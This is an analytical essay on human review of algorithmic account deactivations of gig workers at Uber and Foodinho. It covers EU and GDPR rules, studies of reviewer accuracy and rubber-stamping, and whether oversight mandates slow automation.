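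Without protocols, two reviewers could treat identical cases differently. The professionals in the experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues wanted more guidance on when to override the AI. A useful protocol would tell reviewers what to check and let them depart from the usual result if they record a reason.

### Outsourcing and incentives

There is little public evidence on how outsourcing affects reviews of deactivations. The closest comparison is content moderation, where people decide whether to remove posts that software has flagged. A study quoted by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in its consultation draft found that moderators for a large social network were badly paid and typically had only a few seconds for each item. The researcher concluded that moderators seemed to be employed partly "to suggest human agency when there is actually very little".

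A contractor could review cases carefully if the platform gave it access to the records and permission to reopen accounts. But a contractor paid per case earns more by working faster. Its staff may also have no contact with the people who maintain the software, so they can correct a case without anyone learning why the flag was wrong.

A platform can also lose more money by reopening a fraudster's account than by shutting out an honest courier, whom it can usually replace cheaply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the fraudster costs €500 and replacing the courier costs €50. If *p* is the probability that the worker is honest, reopening the account has an expected cost of €500 × (1 − *p*), and keeping it closed has an expected cost of €50 × *p*. Reopening is cheaper only if *p* is greater than 500/550, or about 91 per cent. A platform that considered only its own costs would therefore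 keep out a worker who was 80 per cent likely to be honest.

If the platform also had to pay every wrongly removed courier €1,000 for lost earnings, it would save money by reopening an account whenever *p* exceeded about 32 per cent. If only one in ten of these couriers claimed the money, the threshold would rise to about 77 per cent. Back pay, which Australia's Fair Work Commission can order, therefore gives platforms a reason to review cases better, but a much weaker one if few workers bring claims.

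Reviewers may adopt their employer's priorities without being told to. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, who saw themselves as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. Small individual bonuses may not change much. Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants an extra £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth, and this had no meaningful effect. Removing penalties may matter more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that employees whose managers measure how many cases they complete should be able to override the software without harming their careers.

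### What an overturn rate can show

A low overturn rate may only mean that most of the flags were right. In a hypothetical case, a careful reviewer receives 10,000 flags, catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones, and mistakenly clears 2 per cent of the right ones.

| | 10% of flags are wrong | 1% of flags are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong flags caught | 700 | 70 |
| Right flags mistakenly cleared | 180 | 198 |
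| Total overturned | 880 (8.8%) | 268 (2.7%) |
| Honest workers still locked out | 300 | 30 |

The reviewer is equally careful in both cases, so an overturn rate of 2.7 per cent doesn't by itself prove rubber-stamping, though it could lead to it. When only 1 per cent of flags are wrong, 198 of the 268 people who get their accounts back have broken the rules. A manager who notices this may tell the reviewer to be stricter, which will make it harder for honest workers to be reinstated.

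A high rate isn't proof of good review either. In the case where 1,000 flags were wrong, a reviewer who reopened 8.8 per cent of the accounts at random would help only about 88 of the 1,000 honest workers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service companies in which managers who overrode job test results more often tended to hire worse employees.

The example assumes that the reviewer catches 70 per cent of wrong flags however rare they are, which is probably too optimistic. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood cells. When only 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 per cent of them. People become less likely to recognise something when they rarely encounter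 it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

If the reviewer in the right-hand column caught only 49 of the 100 wrong flags instead of 70, the overturn rate would fall only from 2.7 to 2.5 per cent. An outsider looking at the rate would barely notice the difference.

Additional reviewers don't necessarily solve this problem. When Epping and colleagues combined the students' judgments by majority vote, the groups missed even more of the rare cancerous cells than individual students did. Uber said that two employees in Krakow decided each permanent deactivation, and that three people checked Manjang's selfies. Extra reviewers can correct one person's slip, but they are less useful if they all expect the flag to be right.

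Real figures are also easy to misread. In Catalonia, officials use software called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that the officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classifies as high-risk reoffend. The officials may be rubber-stamping, but the 3.2 per cent appears to cover all the software's assessments, including low-risk ones that may usually be correct. Judging the officials would require knowing how often they disagreed with the high-risk classifications.

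### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm (*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, 2021). He examined 41 policy documents, mostly proposed or adopted laws. He defines "human oversight" as a person's judgment on a particular prediction or decision, so his criticism applies to what platforms call human decisions and reviews.

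His argument starts from evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, believed matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. If a reviewer can't reliably correct the algorithm, her presence only makes it look safe, and an organisation can introduce a tool it would otherwise have had to improve or abandon. When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame for a system she didn't choose or design.

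Green's best example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision. The court doubted the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, but allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. Green argues that if the court didn't trust the tool, it should have examined it more closely instead of relying on judges to correct it.

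He also criticises Article 22 of the GDPR. It restricts only fully automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to add superficial human involvement. People can use the right to human intervention only by complaining after the harm has happened, and many don't know how.

Manjang's case supports Green's point about false reassurance. Uber called its human review robust even though Manjang's appeal had never reached the responsible team.

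One reply is that Green's evidence doesn't represent real workplaces well enough. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial tasks or abstract arguments. Green himself mentions a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a risk tool's errors.

Deactivations also differ from many of his examples. A judge who disagrees with a risk score is making her own prediction, which nobody can check at the time. A fraud flag usually concerns something that has already happened, so a reviewer can look at the login records, ask the courier for her phone repair receipt, and find out whether the accusation is true. Useful review is therefore more achievable, though much less so when the flag is only a high score.

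Token human review has also become harder to defend in law since Green wrote. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal refused to accept Uber's description of its employees' work without evidence that they influenced the decisions. This gives platforms less incentive to add a superficial reviewer, but only where a worker or regulator is prepared to challenge the review.

Green proposes that a public body should have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, and provide evidence that any human role works in practice. The public would then review the justification, and the body could use the algorithm only if it was approved. Platforms are private companies, so democratic approval fits them poorly, but a regulator could still ask for the same evidence. The EU directive's evaluations every two years come closest to this, but they take place after the software is in use.

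### Better reviewers or better flags?

Review has changed outcomes under fairly specific conditions. People judged more accurately before they saw wrong advice, and some judges outperformed an algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. In Australia, scrutiny by the Fair Work Commission has led platforms to reopen accounts.

Practice on cases that include enough mistakes also helps. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on an app where people label medical images. Only 20 per cent of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these cells in the real work when half of the practice images showed them than when 20 per cent did. A platform could give its reviewers regular practice with flags that it knows to be wrong, and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. None of these experiments involved deactivations, so a platform would have to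 test whether the method worked for its own reviewers.

Improving the software may help as much as improving the review. In the invented example with 1,000 wrong flags, the reviewer leaves 300 honest workers locked out. That number would fall to 150 if she caught 85 per cent of the wrong flags instead of 70, or if the platform halved the number of wrong flags and she didn't improve at all.

If the platform suspends accounts automatically, better flags help more than a better reviewer because they spare 500 honest workers any suspension. With a better reviewer, all 1,000 still lose access until she reaches their cases. This advantage mostly disappears if a person has to decide before anyone loses access, as the EU directive requires.

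*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated errors in American food benefits, varying the quality of the software and of the reviewers separately. When staff also carried out ordinary checks on unflagged cases, poor correction of flagged cases did more damage than errors the software failed to flag, because nobody looked at the flagged cases again. But the simulation always assumed that 80 per cent of flags were right, so it didn't test the effect of reducing false accusations, the improvement that would matter most to couriers.

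When an error affects many workers in the same way, such as a selfie check that closes before they can finish it, repairing the software is better than asking reviewers to correct thousands of cases. For the courier with the failing phone, the software would need information that only she has. It could ask her about the second phone before raising a flag, but someone would still have to judge whether her answer was true.

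A platform also needs careful reviewers to improve its flags, since their corrections are one of the main ways it can learn which flags were wrong. If reviewers approve every flag, the software will look almost always right in the platform's records, and engineers will have little reason to change it.

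## Do these mandates slow the automation of consequential decisions?

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI spreads slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They expect its large economic effects to take decades, as electricity's did. Factories gained little from electric power until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Safety is a major reason for the delay in consequential uses, and regulation often enforces it. If they are right, legal requirements for human control should slow the adoption of software that decides whether someone can work.

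Their evidence includes a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued again in September 2025, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, that AI does good or harm when organisations deploy it, not when developers invent it, so lawmakers, companies and individuals have many chances to intervene. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, again count regulation among the "speed limits" between a new capability and its economic effect. They oppose what they call extraordinary intervention, which tends to restrict activity before there is evidence of harm, burden companies that aren't directly responsible, or bypass normal lawmaking. The GDPR and the Platform Work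 Directive went through the EU's normal legislative procedure and bind the companies that make the decisions, so they are mostly the ordinary kind of regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

### What the claim predicts for platforms

The 2025 essay doesn't discuss deactivation, but it implies that platforms would have automated low-stakes decisions first, such as job offers, and kept people in charge of closing accounts until the software had proved reliable. It also implies that courts and regulators would have made any company that went further pull back.

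Platforms were quick to automate consequential decisions. Uber's software was suspending drivers without human involvement in 2018, the year the GDPR became applicable, and by 2019 Foodinho's software was ranking riders for access to work. Automated suspension appears to be a counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 statement that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation.

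The AI as Normal Technology guide applies its thesis to all AI and to similar technologies that nobody calls AI, so it doesn't help much to defend the thesis by saying that this software was hardly AI. The software did use simple methods. Uber's fraud system applied dozens of rules, and Uber Eats removed Pa Edrissa Manjang under a rule that merely counted failed checks and suspicious logins. Such methods fit the pattern in the authors' list of 50 uses, and a courier locked out by a simple rule loses the same income as one locked out by a neural network.

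Platforms also don't have to wait for workers to adopt a new tool, which is one of the things that usually slows new technology. The guide distinguishes deployment, which makes a tool available, from diffusion, which requires people to change their habits. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, for example, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. But a driver doesn't choose whether to adopt Uber's fraud software, which applies to her the next time she logs in after Uber switches it on.

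### Where the law changed a practice

The best evidence for the thesis is that regulators and courts applied an existing rule, Article 22 of the GDPR, to Uber, Ola and Foodinho without waiting for a law on AI, even though the article mentions neither couriers nor apps. PPC Land lists similar cases elsewhere. Austria's data protection authority ruled against automated credit scoring in September 2025, and in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automatic credit checks on customers before visiting them. Kenya's regulator now requires a way to contest automated decisions with a person who can reverse them.

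Uber also says it dropped the policies the AP condemned, and the AP agrees. The infringements ended in 2022, four years before the fine. When they ended, the AP had been investigating for at least eight months, and drivers had taken Uber to court in Amsterdam. The law may therefore have had an effect sooner than the date of the fine suggests. It is still unclear whether the law was the reason, since Uber might have stopped because the software made too many mistakes.

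The link is clearer at Foodinho. The company completed its missing risk assessments within five months of the Garante's formal accusation in October 2023, but left its misleading deactivation message in place for longer.

The directive's stricter requirement also applies regardless of the technology used, so it covers a fraud rule from 2018 as well as a language model from 2026. Lawmakers don't have to rewrite it for each new kind of model.

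Narayanan and Kapoor might not welcome this support for their thesis. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they warn that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually either turns that person into a rubber stamp or lets a less safe competitor without such checks win. They prefer methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic safety stops. They also criticise laws that consider only whether a decision is fully automated, because a company with good monitoring may then carry the same burden as one with no oversight.

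The criticism that these mandates slow automation is fair for job offers but weaker for deactivations. Deactivations are such a tiny share of a platform's decisions that having a person make them would lose little of the benefit of automation.

### How far the law lags behind

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First inspection of Foodinho, July 2019 | First fine, June 2021 | 1 year 11 months |
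| French drivers' complaint about Uber, 2020 | AP's fine, August 2026 | About 6 years |
| Uber's condemned practices, 2018 | AP's fine, August 2026 | About 8 years |
| Commission's proposal for the directive, December 2021 | Adoption, October 2024 | 2 years 10 months |
| Commission's proposal for the directive, December 2021 | Deadline for national law, December 2026 | 5 years |

Lawmakers took almost three years to agree on the directive, largely because of the dispute over employment status, and then gave governments two more to write national laws. Most of those five years were therefore not spent finding out what platforms did.

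Generative AI spread widely in less time. In August 2024, before the directive was adopted and less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40 per cent of American adults were using it, according to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. They point out that this came to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, because most people used it rarely, so the 40 per cent should not be treated as a measure of economic change. Infrequent use is less reassuring about platforms, where a single company can change the software for all its workers at once.

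The Foodinho case shows that a regulator can act within two years when it handles a case alone. The Uber complaint had to be sent from Paris to Amsterdam, and other European authorities had to be consulted. More staff would help, but the workload is growing too. PPC Land reports that in July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that rising numbers of complaints, partly driven by AI, were straining the authorities' resources.

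There is also pressure to loosen the rules. The proposed change to Article 22 would make some automated decisions easier to defend, and in April 2026 a US State Department official called Europe's fines on technology companies the "biggest single source of friction" in economic relations with the EU, according to Sterling. Rules that take effect late and may soon be loosened give companies little reason to slow automation in advance.

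### Pay and job offers remain automated

The strictest rules apply when a worker loses access to the platform. Software may still set her pay and choose her jobs without a human decision, although the directive lets her demand an explanation and a review of significant decisions.

Uber used to pay drivers a base fare plus fixed rates for time and distance, and kept a 25 per cent commission, according to 24 Chasa's *241 000 шофьори на Uber съдят компанията*, a Bulgarian report based on ITV News. *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, by the campaign group Worker Info Exchange International, says Uber began replacing this system in 2020 with "upfront pricing", which sets a price before each trip, in the UK, the Netherlands and other European markets. In 2022 Uber also made its UK commission variable, and the group claims that Uber sometimes takes more than half the fare.

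The group sent Uber a formal letter in November 2025. ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025) describes this as the first collective legal move of its kind for Uber drivers in the UK and Europe. In the letter, the group demanded a return to transparent pay-setting with human monitoring, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Legal action targets Uber AI pay model*. The group took the case to the Amsterdam District Court in September 2026, six years after upfront pricing began.

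The action covers about 241,000 drivers in the EU and the UK, and the Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* reports that the claim could run into billions of euros. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) says it is mainly for drivers in the UK and the Netherlands. The campaigners allege that Uber sets pay and allocates work by solely automated decisions, and that it unlawfully trained its algorithm on drivers' past data. They want compensation and an order for Uber to stop. Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations.

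Drivers and Uber disagree most sharply about whether Uber personalises pay. Drivers fear that it predicts the lowest fare each of them will accept. Kola Oba, a driver in London, was offered £23 for a trip while a colleague was offered £27 for the same trip, according to The Insider's *Водители Uber подали в суд первый в своем роде иск*. He suspects that he was offered less because he had often accepted low fares. Uber attributes such differences to location data, dynamic pricing, promotions and testing, and denies using drivers' records of accepting or rejecting trips to personalise pay.

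One pair of offers isn't enough to tell whether Uber offers less to drivers who have accepted low fares before. An auditor with Uber's data could check by comparing many offers for similar trips at the same time and place, but outsiders can't do that from screenshots.

In 2023 Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said that the company could do better at "targeting of different trips to different drivers" according to their preferences or behaviour. He was talking about which trips drivers get, whereas Uber's denial concerns the price of a trip, so both statements could be true. Drivers' supporters nevertheless treat his remark as an admission. Even if Uber's denial is true, a driver who kept getting the worse trips would earn less.

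Pay could also fall without personal pricing. Drivers complain that Uber offers less for the return journey after a long trip because they won't want to drive back empty. Software could work that out from the route alone, without the driver's history.

The evidence on earnings comes mostly from the claimants' side. The claimants cite research with Oxford University that found 82 per cent of UK drivers earning less per hour since dynamic pay began, and they estimate that British drivers lost 8 to 16 per cent of their income in the past year. The timing doesn't prove that dynamic pay caused the fall in hourly pay, because drivers would also earn less per hour if more of them competed for the same passengers and waited longer between trips.

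Uber replies that its overall share of fares has stayed relatively flat. That is consistent with drivers' reports of very high commissions on single trips. Cem Kurun, a driver in Zurich, told Swissinfo that he once found a gap of almost 50 per cent between what the passenger paid and what he received. If Uber kept half of one €20 fare and none of a second €20 fare, its average share would be 25 per cent.

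Uber introduced upfront pricing in 2020, before the first Amsterdam rulings and before the directive was proposed, so its move to algorithmic pay should not be attributed to the rules on deactivation. But the rules may give platforms more reason to control drivers through pay and job offers. A platform needs a person to decide to suspend a driver, whereas it can automatically offer her poor fares until she quits, and she will not appear in the deactivation figures. A court might treat a severe enough cut in her offers as a restriction of her account.

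Requiring a person to approve every fare would not solve this. If 241,000 drivers each received ten offers a day, checking each offer for ten seconds would take about 6,700 hours a day, and the checkers would learn almost nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to prefer audits and monitoring in this case. The directive's evaluations every two years are a start, but a pay formula can change many times between them.

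### Language models in support and appeals

On 22 July 2026 Uber cut 10 per cent of the jobs in its customer-service division and for the first time named AI as a reason, according to The Next Web's *Uber cuts 10% of customer-service jobs* (2026). A memo called the group "too complex and siloed" to build AI on. CX Today quoted Megha Yethadka, who runs the division, as saying, "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes."

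Neither report mentions appeals, so the cuts don't show that a language model reads or decides them. The cuts still matter because support staff are often the first to receive a complaint. Manjang's appeal, for example, got stuck with Uber's support teams. A simpler organisation or software that recognised his message as an appeal might have avoided that mistake. Software that replied and then closed the conversation would have made the same mistake at a lower cost.

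The nearest known example is an Uber chatbot that sent an Australian driver "nonsensical" replies about the complaints against him, but it is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model.

The directive bars a language model from deciding to suspend a worker. The model could still sort requests for review, summarise the file and draft the reply. Article 11 doesn't clearly require a person to carry out the review, and a tired reviewer might approve the draft without opening the login records.

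Such drafts would also make a merely formal review harder to recognise. In the Amsterdam appeal, Uber's vague messages to three drivers counted against it. A language model can add details from the file to a rejection in seconds, so a specific, well-written letter will no longer be much evidence that a person considered the case. Courts will have to ask for records of what the reviewer opened and changed.

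### Whether platform work is a fair test

Narayanan and Kapoor draw much of their confidence from fields where strong institutions existed before AI arrived. Doctors who use AI still face malpractice claims, professional codes and rules on medical devices, and they can lose their licence if they let software make a bad decision. A platform employee who wrongly confirms a fraud flag has no licence at risk. Platforms also didn't have to replace an established profession of dispatchers and personnel managers, because they built their businesses on software from the start.

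Uber was suspending drivers without any human involvement in 2018, whereas its self-driving cars in European cities will start with human supervisors. The company sold its self-driving research unit at the end of 2020. Narayanan and Kapoor count its poor safety culture among the reasons, while Fortune (2026) attributes the sale to a lack of money. Uber now expects to commit $10 billion to self-driving cars built by others, and its partners have committed 120,000 vehicles.

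The difference is largely in who bears the consequences of a mistake. If a driverless car injures someone, the public hears about it and the company may lose its permit. If software wrongly suspends a courier, she loses a week's income and another courier takes her orders. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay recognises this problem in social media, where harm is hard to trace to a product and regulators have been slow. It also describes how factories and mines neglected safety as long as the harm fell on others. Platform work resembles those cases more than it resembles medicine or aviation, so its failures are weak evidence of how quickly hospitals will hand decisions to AI, and better evidence about other workplaces where people are easy to replace and mistakes are hard to see, such as warehouses.

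Critics of the thesis that these mandates slow automation have the stronger argument about speed. They can fairly point out that platforms automated first, that drivers suffered the consequences for years, and that the decisions which shape drivers' daily income are still largely automatic. "Slowing" automation suggests that companies hesitate before they introduce it, but Uber and Foodinho had to be challenged afterwards. Supporters can still fairly claim that institutions made some automated decisions costly and helped to establish a stricter rule, without an emergency law or a ban on the technology. New platforms will provide a better test of the directive, because they can have people decide suspensions from their first day or do so only after a regulator notices the lack of human review.
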